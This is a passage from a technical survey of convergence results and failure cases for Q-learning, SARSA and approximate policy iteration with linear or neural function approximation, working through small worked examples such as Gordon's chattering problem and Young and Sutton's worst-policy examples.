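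To guarantee this, they assume that each state has a single best action. Let ε be small enough that any Q within ε of Q* for every pair has the same greedy policy. Anything below half the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions will do. Since √(2f) is at least 1 − γ times the largest error in Q, it is enough that some weight achieves

f(θ) ≤ ½(1 − γ)²ε².

The theorem as printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly divides by (1 − γ)² instead of multiplying.

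This test is hard to apply because ε depends on the gaps between the optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn. It is also strict, since with γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap of 1, f must be below about 0.0000125. In the one-state example the gap is 4, so f must be below 0.08, but its minimum is 1.24. The test therefore fails, even though the conclusion holds because the sublevel set contains only positive weights for any level between 1.24 and 7.93.

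### When the features can represent Q*

If Q* is a weighted sum of the features, f is zero at the weights that represent Q*. Every global minimum of f then has zero residual, so it also represents Q*. If each state has a single best action, the test above holds automatically. The global minima of J may not all represent Q*, even when the features can, because the projected Bellman equation may have other solutions. Being able to represent Q* also does not ensure that gradient descent finds a global minimum of f.

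According to Mehta and Meyn, *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (Avrachenkov et al., 2021) proves that such a method converges, but under strong assumptions, including realizability and a unique stationary point of the objective. Together, these two assumptions imply that Q* is the only stationary point, so they rule out the local minima that would otherwise be the main obstacle.

Mehta and Meyn found numerically that the second assumption can fail when the first holds. They used a process with two states and two actions, and one of their two features was Q* itself. When they ran stochastic gradient descent on the mean squared Bellman residual with softmax exploration, the average update was zero at two points, and each run converged to one or the other. With purely random exploration, Q* was the only such point, and the method reached it from every start. The exploration policy determines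 how often each state-action pair is visited, and therefore how much weight its residual receives. With softmax exploration, these frequencies change with θ, but the update omits this dependence, so it is not exactly the gradient of a single objective.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

So far, a residual of zero has implied the optimal policy because T* has had only one fixed point. The contraction argument proves this for bounded value functions, but in control problems with a continuous, unbounded state, values can grow without limit and the Bellman equation can have several solutions.

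The standard case is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the costs are quadratic. Take a single number x as the state, an action u that leads to x + u, a cost of x² + u² per step and no discounting. If V(x) = px² is the predicted total cost, the Bellman equation is

px² = minᵤ [ x² + u² + p(x + u)² ].

For p above −1, the best action is −px/(1 + p), and the equation reduces to p² − p − 1 = 0. One solution is p = 1.618, whose policy multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step and is optimal. The other is p = −0.618, whose policy multiplies the state by 2.618, so the state and the costs grow without limit. This second solution gives a negative total cost even though no cost is negative. Its Bellman residual is still exactly zero.

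*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) extends this to a state with n dimensions. In continuous time, the dynamics and costs define a matrix with 2n eigenvalues, which come in pairs λ and −λ. Any n of the eigenvectors can yield a solution, and their eigenvalues determine how the controlled system behaves. The system is stable only if all n eigenvalues have negative real parts. Exactly one choice satisfies this, provided the actions can steer every part of the state and the costs depend, directly or through the dynamics, on every part of it.

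You and colleagues count at least (2n choose n) solutions, which is 184,756 for n = 10. This count includes asymmetric matrices, which solve the matrix equation but do not correspond to a quadratic solution of the Bellman equation, so it overstates the number of value functions. If the eigenvalues are real and distinct, a symmetric solution takes one eigenvalue from each pair, which leaves 2ⁿ solutions, or 1,024 for n = 10. On either count, only one solution is optimal and stabilising.

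You and colleagues show that value-based methods can converge to unstable solutions, and they attribute this to how many there are. But the number of solutions does not determine how often a method reaches each one. In the one-dimensional example, the residual is

x² · [ 2 − p − 1/(1 + p) ].

The squared Bellman residual is zero at both solutions and has a ridge between them at p = 0. Gradient descent therefore reaches the optimal solution from any positive p and the unstable one from any p between −1 and 0. Initialising the value function to zero, a natural choice, starts gradient descent exactly on the ridge.

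For p above −1, the policy stabilises the system exactly when p is positive. Among these policies, the squared residual has only one stationary point, the optimal solution. You et al. impose a similar restriction with a neural network whose output is positive definite, meaning zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. This excludes the unstable solutions by construction, and they report that it also works for nonlinear systems.

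## SARSA with linear features

Q-learning can diverge because it learns about the greedy policy from data generated by a different, fixed behaviour policy. SARSA evaluates the same policy that generates its data, which keeps the weights bounded under mild conditions. But the data change whenever the greedy policy does, and SARSA can keep switching between policies forever.

### One policy per greedy region

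Under ε-greedy exploration, all weight vectors in a greedy region produce the same behaviour policy. Inside a region, SARSA is therefore ordinary temporal-difference evaluation of one policy from that policy's own data. The average update is b − Aθ, where A and b are both computed for this policy, and A is positive definite by the proof for policy evaluation. On average, the update therefore moves θ towards A⁻¹b, the solution for that policy.

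In the one-state example with features 1 and 3,

A = E[φ²] − γE[φ]²,

where the averages run over the agent's own choices. Since E[φ]² is at most E[φ²], A is positive for every policy. Q-learning with equally likely actions had A = 5 − 6γ for positive θ, which is negative at γ = 0.9.

The table shows what SARSA does at γ = 0.9 if the agent chooses randomly 10% of the time. The first action is greedy when θ is negative and the second when θ is positive.

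| Rewards | Solution when the first action is greedy | Solution when the second action is greedy | Behaviour of θ | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 12.2 | 0.19 | goes to 0.19 from any start | second action, the worse one |
| −4, 0 | −12.2 | −0.19 | goes to −12.2 from any start | first action, the worse one |
| 4, −1 | 11.7 | −2.6 | goes to 0 from any start | keeps switching |

With rewards of 4 and 0, SARSA converges where Q-learning diverged, but it settles on the worse policy.

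With rewards of 4 and −1, each policy's solution for θ lies in the region where the other policy is greedy. While θ is negative, the agent mostly takes the first action, and the updates move θ up towards 11.7. Once θ crosses zero, the second action becomes greedy and the updates move θ down towards −2.6. The greedy policy therefore switches endlessly while the weights stay bounded, which is called chattering. With decreasing step sizes, θ converges to zero, but the policy does not converge. The average update is −2.65 just above zero and 3.65 just below it, so θ must be positive about 58% of the time for the updates to cancel. The greedy policy has a return of −10 when θ is positive and 40 when θ is negative.

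Adding 1 to both rewards would stop the chattering without changing which action is better. But θ would then settle at 0.24, where the greedy policy always takes the worse action.

### Gordon's example

The best-known case of chattering comes from a 1996 internal report by Geoffrey Gordon. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) describe and rerun the problem in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*. Each episode begins in the same state, where the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. The choice earns no reward. The upper path leads to a state with a reward of −2 and the lower path to one with a reward of −1, after which the episode ends. Each of the two initial actions has its own weight, but the two later states share a third weight.

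With no discounting and 10% random choices, the agent takes the greedy path 95% of the time. The shared weight therefore moves towards −1.95 when the upper path is greedy and towards −1.05 when the lower path is. The estimates for the two initial actions both follow the shared weight, so all three weights are equal at either policy's solution. The two actions then tie, which puts both solutions exactly on the border between the regions, unlike those in the one-state example.

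The chattering happens because the greedy action's estimate learns 19 times as fast as the other. If the shared weight is below both estimates, both fall, but the greedy one falls faster and soon loses its lead. The two paths then alternate rapidly as the greedy choice, and all three weights move towards −1.5. If random rewards push the shared weight above both estimates, the greedy one rises faster and keeps its lead. If the lower path is greedy when this happens, the shared weight keeps rising towards −1.05. The upper path's estimate gradually catches up until noise puts it ahead, and the weights fall again.

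According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon found that a smaller discount factor or a decaying step size slows this chattering but does not end it. The chattering occurs even though the features can represent the optimal policy, which is encoded by any weights that rank the lower path above the upper one.

### The region theorem

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) proves that SARSA's weights converge with probability 1 to a bounded region if the agent changes its policy only between episodes. The weights may still chatter within that region, but they don't diverge. The theorem assumes the usual step-size conditions, features without redundancy, and episodes that end with probability 1 under every policy. It also covers V(0), the state-value method behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon, but not the neural network that program used.

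During any one episode, SARSA takes a step towards the solution for the current policy. For a policy π with matrix A and vector b, let m be the smallest value of xᵀAx over vectors x of length 1. Then

θᵀ(b − Aθ) ≤ ‖b‖·‖θ‖ − m‖θ‖²,

which is negative once ‖θ‖ exceeds ‖b‖/m. Beyond that distance, the average update for π shortens θ. A finite process has finitely many ε-greedy policies, so some ball is large enough for all of them. Outside it, every average update points inwards, however often the policy switches.

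The ball in this argument must contain the solutions for all the policies. In the one-state example with rewards of 4 and −1, it must stretch from −2.6 to 11.7, although θ ends up at zero. Gordon acknowledged that the bound is too loose to suggest that the learned values are useful. He expected much tighter bounds to be possible when only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period.

The theorem also does not establish which policies the agent follows inside the region, how long it keeps each one, or whether any of them is good. It does not cover the usual form of SARSA, which can change the policy at every step. Gopalan and Thoppe later proved boundedness for that form, but they assumed that each state is an independent draw from the current policy's long-run distribution. Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes so fast.

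### Policies that change smoothly

An ε-greedy policy jumps when two estimates cross. A common smooth alternative is the ε-softmax policy, which chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise uses softmax probabilities, proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ is the inverse of the σ used with Greedy-GQ, and as it falls to zero, the policy becomes ε-greedy. A policy is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, with constant C, if

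|π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s)| ≤ C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

for any two weight vectors and the policies they produce. For ε-softmax, C is proportional to (1 − ε)/τ, so a higher temperature means a smoother policy. De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, meaning a weight vector that solves the evaluation equation for its own policy. It does not guarantee that the weights reach one.

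*A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (Perkins and Precup, 2002) proves that a slower version of SARSA converges. This version holds the policy fixed until the weights have converged, then computes a new policy from them and repeats. If every action's probability stays above some fixed minimum, a small change in the policy causes at most a proportional change in how often each state-action pair occurs. A, b and the solution A⁻¹b then also change at most proportionally. One round therefore multiplies the distance between two policies by at most CK, where K depends on the process and the features. If C is below 1/K, each round is a contraction, and the policies converge to the same limit from any starting policy.

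The theorem does not give the value of K, which depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent does not know. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a large C and reducing it whenever a round fails to contract. They also construct an example in which the policies do not converge because C is too large.

Melo and colleagues extended the result in 2008 to SARSA that updates its policy at every step. If C is small enough, the weights converge with probability 1. To see why, let θ* be a fixed point with matrix A* and vector b*, and let A and b belong to the policy at θ. Since b* = A*θ*, the average update is

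b − Aθ = −A(θ − θ*) + (b − b*) − (A − A*)θ*.

The first term moves θ towards θ* at a rate that has a positive lower bound over all sufficiently exploratory policies. The other two terms are at most proportional to C‖θ − θ*‖, so the first term dominates if C is small. The printed proof splits the update differently and, unlike the split above, requires the largest difference between A and A* over all weights to go to zero as C does. This may not happen, because even a high-temperature softmax policy becomes nearly greedy when the weights are large enough.

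*Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang, 2019) adds a rate of convergence. After T steps, the expected squared distance to θ* is at most of order log³T / T. This is a bound on the distance to the solution itself, unlike the bounds for Greedy-GQ. The algorithm includes an extra step that pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball of fixed radius R.

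Their proof is difficult mainly because the policy never stays the same long enough for the data to reach its long-run distribution. They compare the actual run with a hypothetical one whose policy was frozen about log T steps earlier. Small steps and a smooth policy keep the two runs close, and the frozen run approaches a long-run distribution. The convergence rate stays the same if the agent makes any fixed number of updates between policy changes, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the weights to converge before changing the policy, as it does in the 2002 algorithm.

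### The price of smoothness

These theorems require a policy that responds only weakly to the estimates, which limits how often the agent can choose the action with the highest estimated value. In the one-state example with rewards of 4 and −1, Zou and colleagues' condition requires a temperature of at least about 36, even with the smallest usable R. No action's probability can then exceed 0.505. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that in the extreme case where C is zero, the method is just TD(0) with no policy improvement.

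The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, the mean dynamics converge to a unique limit at any positive temperature, but lowering the temperature makes the policy worse. At very high temperatures, the agent takes each action half the time and gets a return of 15. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of taking the worse action at this limit rises to 0.57 and the return falls to 11.4. The limiting θ is positive at every temperature, so its greedy policy always takes the worse action.

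Tabular SARSA reaches Q* because exploration gradually disappears. Melo and colleagues explain that this does not work with linear features because the policy approaches a greedy one as exploration fades. A greedy policy is generally discontinuous, so the smoothness condition fails. Their revised version of November 2026 adds that the softmax temperature would also have to decay slowly. In 2002, Perkins and Precup knew of no guarantee on the quality of the limiting policy, and in 2019 Zou and colleagues still listed this as an important open problem.

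### Reward size and the return of chattering

Zhang and colleagues studied policies with larger Lipschitz constants. They also confine the weights to a ball, here of radius R, but replace the requirement of a small C with one on the product of C and the largest reward. Let L be proportional to this product and less than 1. The expected distance from the weights to a unique point then falls to at most

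6√2 · L(1 + 4R) / (η(1 − L)),

where η is a positive constant that depends on the problem. With suitable step sizes, the remaining error shrinks at a rate of log t / √t.

The result therefore allows any Lipschitz constant, but only if the rewards are small enough. For a softmax policy, this restriction depends partly on the choice of scale, because multiplying the rewards, the initial weights and the temperature by the same number multiplies all later weights by that number and leaves every action probability unchanged. Small rewards at a low temperature are therefore equivalent to larger rewards at a higher one. A more substantial gain over the 2019 result is that the condition on L does not involve R, which practitioners usually make very large.

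However, the region grows with R, so the theorem confines the weights to a fraction of the ball rather than to a fixed distance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the region can be very large compared with other quantities in the problem. Even with a table, their theorem proves convergence only to a region, and it does not cover how well the policy performs.

One experiment varied the reward size on Gordon's problem, using an ε-softmax policy with ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.01, without projecting the weights onto a ball. At a temperature of 0.01, the weights chattered. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 eliminated the chattering. With the rewards multiplied by 4, the weights chattered but did not diverge, even though the theorem no longer applied. The paper plots single runs, because averaging over runs can cancel the peaks and valleys.

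The mean dynamics explain this pattern. At any positive temperature τ, the only fixed point has all three weights at −1.5, so the two paths tie. Near this point, a small gap between the estimates for the two paths shrinks unless the shared weight exceeds the average of those estimates by more than about 1.1τ, which is 0.011 at the temperature used, τ = 0.01. Random rewards make the shared weight fluctuate around that average by about 0.03, which is enough to restart the chattering. Scaling the rewards by 0.1 reduces the fluctuations to 0.003, and scaling them by 4 increases them to 0.12.

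Once the chattering stops, the weights have converged, but the agent has learned no preference for the better path and takes each one half the time. Its average return is −1.5, while always taking the lower path would earn −1.

Smaller steps also reduce the fluctuations, so decreasing step sizes should eventually end the chattering with a softmax policy. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports this in its experiments with SARSA at a temperature of 0.01. With an ε-greedy policy the threshold is zero, so even tiny fluctuations can restart the switching. This fits Gordon's observation that a decaying step size only slows the switching.

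### Episodes and recent variants

The convergence theorems from 2002, 2008 and 2019 assume a process that never ends and has a long-run distribution over states. Palmborg (2023), in *Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a similar result for episodes of random length. Her version of SARSA updates the weights and the policy only at the end of each episode. It converges with probability 1 if the policy keeps exploring and its Lipschitz constant is small enough. The proof replaces the long-run distribution with the expected number of visits to each state-action pair during an episode.

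The theorem requires either that an episode can start with any state-action pair or that every step has some chance of ending the episode. Without discounting, Gordon's problem meets neither condition, because every episode starts in the same state and the first step never ends it. Discounting satisfies the second condition, since a discount factor γ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step.

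Recent extensions of SARSA still focus on smooth policies. The 2025 paper on federated SARSA considers several agents that learn together in different environments. It reports that an earlier analysis of this setting proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends on how much the environments differ. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) modifies the updates to adapt the effective step size, which makes learning more stable. According to its survey of earlier work, linear SARSA converges to a unique fixed point if the Lipschitz constant is sufficiently small.

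## Approximate policy iteration that settles on the worst policy

Approximate policy iteration finishes evaluating each policy before improving it, whereas SARSA changes its policy while its estimates are still moving. It fits a value function to the current policy as closely as the features allow, switches to the policy that is greedy for the fitted values, and repeats. With a table, this procedure reaches the optimal policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) constructs three small examples with shared weights. The procedure cycles forever in one, reaches a result that depends on the initial policy in another, and always ends at the worst policy in the third.

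### Three examples with the same two paths

Each episode starts in state A, where the agent goes left or right. The left path leads through B and D, the right path through C and E, and then the episode ends. There are no other choices, no randomness and no discounting. In all three examples, going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The value function has one weight for A, one that B and E share, and one that C and D share.

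The evaluation step minimises the squared error in the fitted values, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it. Let ρ be the probability of going right. The agent then visits C and E in a fraction ρ of episodes, and B and D in the rest. The best value for a shared weight is the average of the two true values, weighted by these visits:

V(B) = V(E) = (1 − ρ)v(B) + ρv(E)

V(C) = V(D) = ρv(C) + (1 − ρ)v(D)

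Here V is the fitted value and v is the true value. The first step earns nothing on either path, so v(B) is always 0, v(C) is always 2, and the greedy step in A compares V(B) with V(C). The examples differ only in when the later rewards arrive, which changes v(D) and v(E).

| Example | Rewards on the left path | Rewards on the right path | V(B) | V(C) | Greedy choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
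| 1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1, 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | right if ρ < ½, left if ρ > ½ |
| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 3, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | right if ρ > ¼, left if ρ < ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | always left |

In the first example, an agent that always goes left fits values of 0 for B and 1 for C, so it switches to going right. It then fits 3 for B and 2 for C and switches back. The policy alternates forever, much like the chattering of SARSA.

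In the second example, each of the two policies is greedy with respect to the values it produces, so the initial policy determines which one the procedure ends with. Always going left gives 0 for B and −1 for C, while always going right gives −1 for B and 2 for C.

In the third example, V(B) exceeds V(C) by 1 for every value of ρ. Whatever the initial policy, the agent takes the left path after one round and keeps taking it. The weights converge to the same unique solution from every starting point, so the first four of the five claims hold, but the resulting policy is the worst available.

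### Where the values are fitted and where they are used

Suppose the agent in the third example always goes right. It visits A, C and E, and their fitted values of 2, 2 and 3 are exactly correct. But the weight that gives E its value of 3 also gives B a value of 3, although B is worth 0. The agent never visits B, so this error doesn't count in the fit. The greedy step then compares B with C and sends the agent left. There the agent corrects the value of B to 0, but C now shares D's value of −1, so going right looks even worse.

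The evaluation step thus fits values where the current policy goes, while the greedy step also uses them where it does not go. Bootstrapping, the practice of building targets from other estimates, plays no part in this, because policy iteration here fits the true values directly. The features are not too weak to express the optimal policy either, since any weights with V(C) above V(B) encode it. They can even evaluate that policy with zero error in every state it visits. They cannot represent the true values of all five states at once, because B and E differ. (The next section includes a worst-policy example for discounted Q-learning.)

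The classic guarantee for approximate policy iteration assumes a small error in every state. Young and Sutton note that Rémi Munos identified conditions in 2003 under which bounding a weighted average of the squared errors is enough. Without such conditions, a small average error over the states the current policy visits guarantees little, because that average leaves out B when the agent always goes right.

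A policy can deteriorate even when the agent visits every state. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) shows this with two states whose true values under the optimal policy are 0.64 and 1.44. Each state's value is estimated as a weight times a single feature, which is 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the estimates rank the states correctly only if the weight is negative. Temporal-difference learning started at a weight of −10, which encodes the optimal policy, and converged to 0.88. The resulting estimates of 1.76 and 0.88 are much more accurate than the initial −20 and −10, but they rank the states in the wrong order. Since no reward is negative, evaluating any policy gives a positive weight, so policy iteration would stay at the worse policy.

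Weaver and Baxter found a temporary version of this effect in backgammon. They trained a copy of a simple network on games played by the original, and measured the copy's value error and its share of wins against a fixed opponent. The share of wins fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and during part of that decline the value error fell by about half.

### Which algorithms behave this way

Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration, which fits one-step targets instead of complete returns, has the same fixed points as policy iteration in all three examples. They then test three learning algorithms with 30 runs each: Q-learning with 5% random exploration and two actor-critic methods, which gradually adjust a softmax policy using learned state values. One actor-critic method learns its values from complete returns and the other by TD(0).

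In the first example, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two paths, with nearly equal estimates for B and C. According to the formulas above, the estimates tie at ρ = ½, where the average return is 1 instead of 2. In the second example, all three algorithms reached one solution or the other, depending on the run, although some runs of the TD(0) version seemed to reach neither. In the third, all three consistently converged to the worse path. Q-learning at first favoured the better path, then abruptly switched to the worse one as its estimates became more accurate.

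The same problem can arise in neural networks even when states don't explicitly share weights. Young and Sutton gave each state its own position on a line and trained a deep Q-network with one hidden layer to estimate action values from that position. Two hidden units can divide the line into roughly three segments. Because of the order of the states, a network that fits the right path must then give B and E similar values, and one that fits the left path must give C and D similar values.

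With four hidden units, the agent learned to perform well in all three examples, though very slowly in the third. With two hidden units, it oscillated in the first example. In the second, many runs approached the worse solution, but all of them eventually found the better one. In the third, 7 of the 30 runs ended with nearly tied estimates and a policy that kept switching, and most of the rest settled on the worse path.

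A large enough network therefore avoided the failure here. Young and Sutton doubt that size will always be enough, because agents may have to act in worlds far larger than their networks. They note that common benchmarks provide little evidence on this, because an Atari game occupies 2–4 kilobytes, while the weights of a leading agent can take up more than 4,000.

Policy-gradient learning from complete returns does not have this problem. It follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return, so the best representable policy is always a global maximum of its objective. It can still stop at a local maximum. Its estimates are also noisy, which is the main reason for using learned values.

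### Targets that no single policy can achieve

Bootstrapping can also cause what Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018). Q-learning chooses the maximising action separately in each next state. With limited features, there may be no weight vector that makes all of those choices greedy at once. The targets then include returns that no representable greedy policy could achieve.

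The main example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action a₂ moves to the next state, except in the fourth, where it earns 2 and ends the episode. Action a₁ ends the episode, but in the first state it also earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to the fourth state instead. All other rewards are zero. Taking a₂ everywhere would earn 2, but the features rule this out. The estimated value of a₂ is 0.8θ₁ in the second state and −θ₁ in the third, while that of a₁ is zero in both, so the agent can prefer a₂ in one of these states but never in both.

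The best representable policy takes a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the fourth, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1·2 = 0.5. Q-learning fails to find this policy. If the agent explores by choosing both actions equally often, the weights converge to about (−0.235, 0.279). The estimates in the fourth state are then 0.279 for a₁ and 0.235 for a₂, so the greedy policy takes a₁ there and has an expected return of only 0.3.

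The update for a₂ in the second state causes the error. When θ₁ is negative, the target is the third state's estimate for a₂, which is positive. Q-learning raises θ₁ to match this target, which lowers the estimates for a₂ in the third and fourth states. But an agent that takes a₂ in the second state cannot also take it in the third. If the target uses a₁ in the third state instead, the weights converge to about (−0.308, 0.282), and a₂ correctly becomes the greedy action in the fourth state.

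Delusional bias can also make a short-sighted agent outperform a far-sighted one. In another example from Lu and colleagues, the features allow only two greedy policies: always a₁, worth 1.9, and always a₂, worth 2. Taking a₁ first and then a₂ would earn 2.1, but neither policy does this. With γ = 1, Q-learning's estimate for the first a₁ still includes the value of taking a₂ next, and it ends up always taking a₁. With γ = 0, the estimate includes only the immediate reward, and Q-learning learns the better policy.

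### Keeping the choices consistent

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose storing several values for each state-action pair. Each value comes with an information set, the set of weight vectors whose greedy policies make the choices on which that value depends. An update combines two values only if their information sets overlap, which rules out combinations that no weight vector can realise. At the end, the algorithm picks the information set with the highest value in the initial state. Lu and colleagues prove that this finds the best representable policy when the model is known, and that a version of Q-learning also does so under the usual conditions on sampling and step sizes.

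Tests of the new method used a 4×4 grid with four random features and a 5×5 grid with five. Ordinary value iteration and Q-learning with these features produced policies with a value of zero in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the unrestricted optimum.

The method requires a lot of computation. With linear features, checking whether choices are compatible means solving a system of linear inequalities, but for neural networks the check is NP-hard. The number of information sets is polynomial in the number of states only if the number of features is fixed. With two actions, n states and d features, the bound on computation per iteration includes a factor of n²ᵈ, which is 10⁴⁰ for 100 states and 10 features. The algorithm covered by the proof also stores its values in a table, so the features restrict the policy but do not help the agent generalise.

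Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, developed an approximation that requires less computation but gives up the guarantee. They penalize a network when its greedy actions disagree with those used to compute its earlier targets, and they train several networks that commit to different choices. They tested the method on 59 Atari games, retraining only the last layer of existing networks. The average benefit was modest. Compared with training equally many networks without the penalty, the method improved scores by at least 10% in 16 games and by 1–10% in 19, made little difference in 16, and lowered scores by more than 1% in 8.

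Consistent targets alone would not prevent the failures in Young and Sutton's examples, because only state A offers a meaningful choice and so no target combines incompatible actions. The exact algorithm would find the right path, but only because its table stores separate values for B and E.

### Fixing the data distribution

Young and Sutton acknowledge that fitting values to a fixed distribution, as Greedy-GQ does, might reduce these problems. In their examples, this means holding ρ constant during evaluation. The fitted values then no longer change with the greedy policy, so the oscillation disappears and each example has a single solution.

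That solution can still be the wrong one. In the first example, data from an agent that goes right 95% of the time give 2.85 for B and 1.95 for C, so the greedy policy goes left. Data from an agent that goes right only 5% of the time lead to the optimal policy. In the third example, the greedy policy goes left for every ρ. Temporal-difference learning on the same data does not help, because its solution also puts B at least 1 above C.

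Giving more weight to B and C, the states that the greedy step compares, would help in the third example. With ρ = ½, the fit ranks C above B if errors in B and C count more than twice as much as errors in D and E. No behaviour policy can produce such data from A, since every episode that visits B also visits D. The agent would need to reweight its data or start some episodes elsewhere, and it would have to know which states need more weight.

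A fixed distribution also prevents the agent from gathering better data as it improves. Young and Sutton warn that the behaviour policy can then limit the agent's performance.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured a related problem on Atari games. They trained a deep Q-network until its policy was near-optimal, froze it, and let an identical copy continue learning from the frozen network's play. The copy's performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. An active agent that overestimates an action will try it and discover the mistake, but the copy could not do this because the frozen network chose all the actions.

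In a related experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained two networks with different initial weights on the same data, which only one of them, the active network, had generated. The passive network did much worse, and giving it the active network's bootstrap targets closed only a small part of the gap. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. The passive network did better when the active one explored more at random, as one would expect if the errors come from rarely tried actions.

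### Constraining the values in every state

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, change the evaluation step instead of the data. Their reliable policy iteration does not look for the most accurate fit. If T_μ is the Bellman operator for the current policy μ and f the previous estimate, it chooses the representable function g farthest from f that satisfies

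T_μg ≥ g ≥ f

for every state-action pair, whether or not the agent visits it. The second inequality ensures that estimates never fall. The first ensures that they never exceed the true values of μ, because applying T_μ repeatedly can only raise g and eventually reaches those values. The performance of successive policies may still drop, but never below the estimates.

In a simulated inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 75 random features, two older methods produced estimates very close to the true returns, but reliable policy iteration found better policies on average. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stop improving when no representable function both satisfies the constraints and improves on the current estimates.

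The guarantee does not exclude the worst policy. In Young and Sutton's third example, with a discount factor just below 1 and distance measured by the Euclidean norm, D ends the episode with a reward of −1. C shares its estimate with D, so that estimate can never exceed −1, and going right is estimated at no more than about −1. The estimate for going left can rise to its true value of about 0. The method therefore settles on going left, with estimates that never exceed the true returns, even though going right would return about 2.

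## Epsilon-greedy Q-learning when the optimal values are representable

The features in Young and Sutton's examples could express the optimal policy, but not the true values of every state. If the features can represent Q* exactly, a condition called realizability, then the weights for Q* solve the projected Bellman equation whatever data the agent collects, because the average TD error at Q* is zero for every state-action pair. In *Does DQN Learn?* (2026, first posted in 2022 under a different title), Gopalan and Thoppe use a two-state problem to show that Q-learning can still end up at other weights, and they work out where the weights can go under ε-greedy exploration.

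### Three runs from the same start

The problem has states s₁ and s₂, actions a₁ and a₂, and a discount factor of 0.9. There are two features for each state-action pair, and the first is the pair's optimal value, so the weights (1, 0) represent Q* exactly. The transition probabilities and rewards in the paper's appendix give these returns for the four deterministic policies:

| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Return from s₁ | Return from s₂ |
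|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | a₁ | 2.58 | 1.91 |
| a₂ | a₂ | 0.39 | −0.55 |
| a₁ | a₁ | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| a₁ | a₂ | −2.38 | −2.76 |

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of DQN, which adds a target network and a replay buffer to Q-learning. The buffer stores recent experiences so that the agent can learn from random samples of them. Their buffer held 10 experiences, the step size was 2/n at step n, and the agent chose a random action 5% of the time.

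All three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to Q*. Another converged to weights whose greedy policy takes a₂ in both states. In the third, the greedy action was always a₁ in s₁ but kept changing in s₂, so the greedy policy switched endlessly between the two worst policies in the table.

### Filling the jumps between regions

To explain these outcomes, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the weight space into greedy regions. The greedy action in s₁ is a₂ if θ₂ is below 0.86θ₁, and the greedy action in s₂ is a₁ if θ₂ is above −0.19θ₁. The boundaries of these conditions are two lines through the origin, which cut the plane into four cones, one for each policy.

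Within the cone of a policy **a**, the average update has the same linear form as before:

b_**a** − A_**a**θ.

The data come from the ε-greedy version of **a**, while the targets use **a** itself. The update moves the weights towards A_**a**⁻¹b_**a**, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its cone, the weights can settle there. If it lies outside, they eventually reach a border, where the greedy policy changes and A and b jump.

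An ordinary differential equation can't describe what happens at some of these borders. In the earlier one-state SARSA example with rewards of 4 and −1, the average update was 3.65 when the weight was just below zero and −2.65 when it was just above. Both updates push the weight back toward zero, so it cannot leave, but neither update is zero, so under the equation it cannot stay there either.

The remedy is a differential inclusion, which permits a set of directions at each point instead of a single one:

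dθ/dt ∈ h(θ).

h(θ) contains only the usual average update when θ is inside a cone, and every weighted average of the tied policies' updates when θ is on a border. In the SARSA example, h(0) is the interval from −2.65 to 3.65, which contains zero, so the weight may stay at zero. Maei and colleagues used the same construction for Greedy-GQ, whose dynamics also reduce an objective, J. Q-learning has no such objective in general, so its analysis has to study the dynamics directly.

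### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The main theorem covers linear Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration, with or without a replay buffer and a target network. It assumes that:

- every ε-greedy policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, which the process approaches from any start;
- no feature is redundant;
- the step sizes meet the usual conditions, and the target network adapts on a faster time scale than the main weights;
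- each state is an independent draw from the long-run distribution of the current policy or, with a replay buffer, of a recent one.

If the weights also stay bounded, then with probability 1 they converge to a closed, connected set that is invariant and "internally chain transitive" under the differential inclusion. Invariant means that from any point in the set, some solution stays in the set for all past and future time. Chain transitive means one can get from any point in the set to any other by following solutions for long periods, with arbitrarily small jumps between them. The set can be a single resting point or a closed loop.

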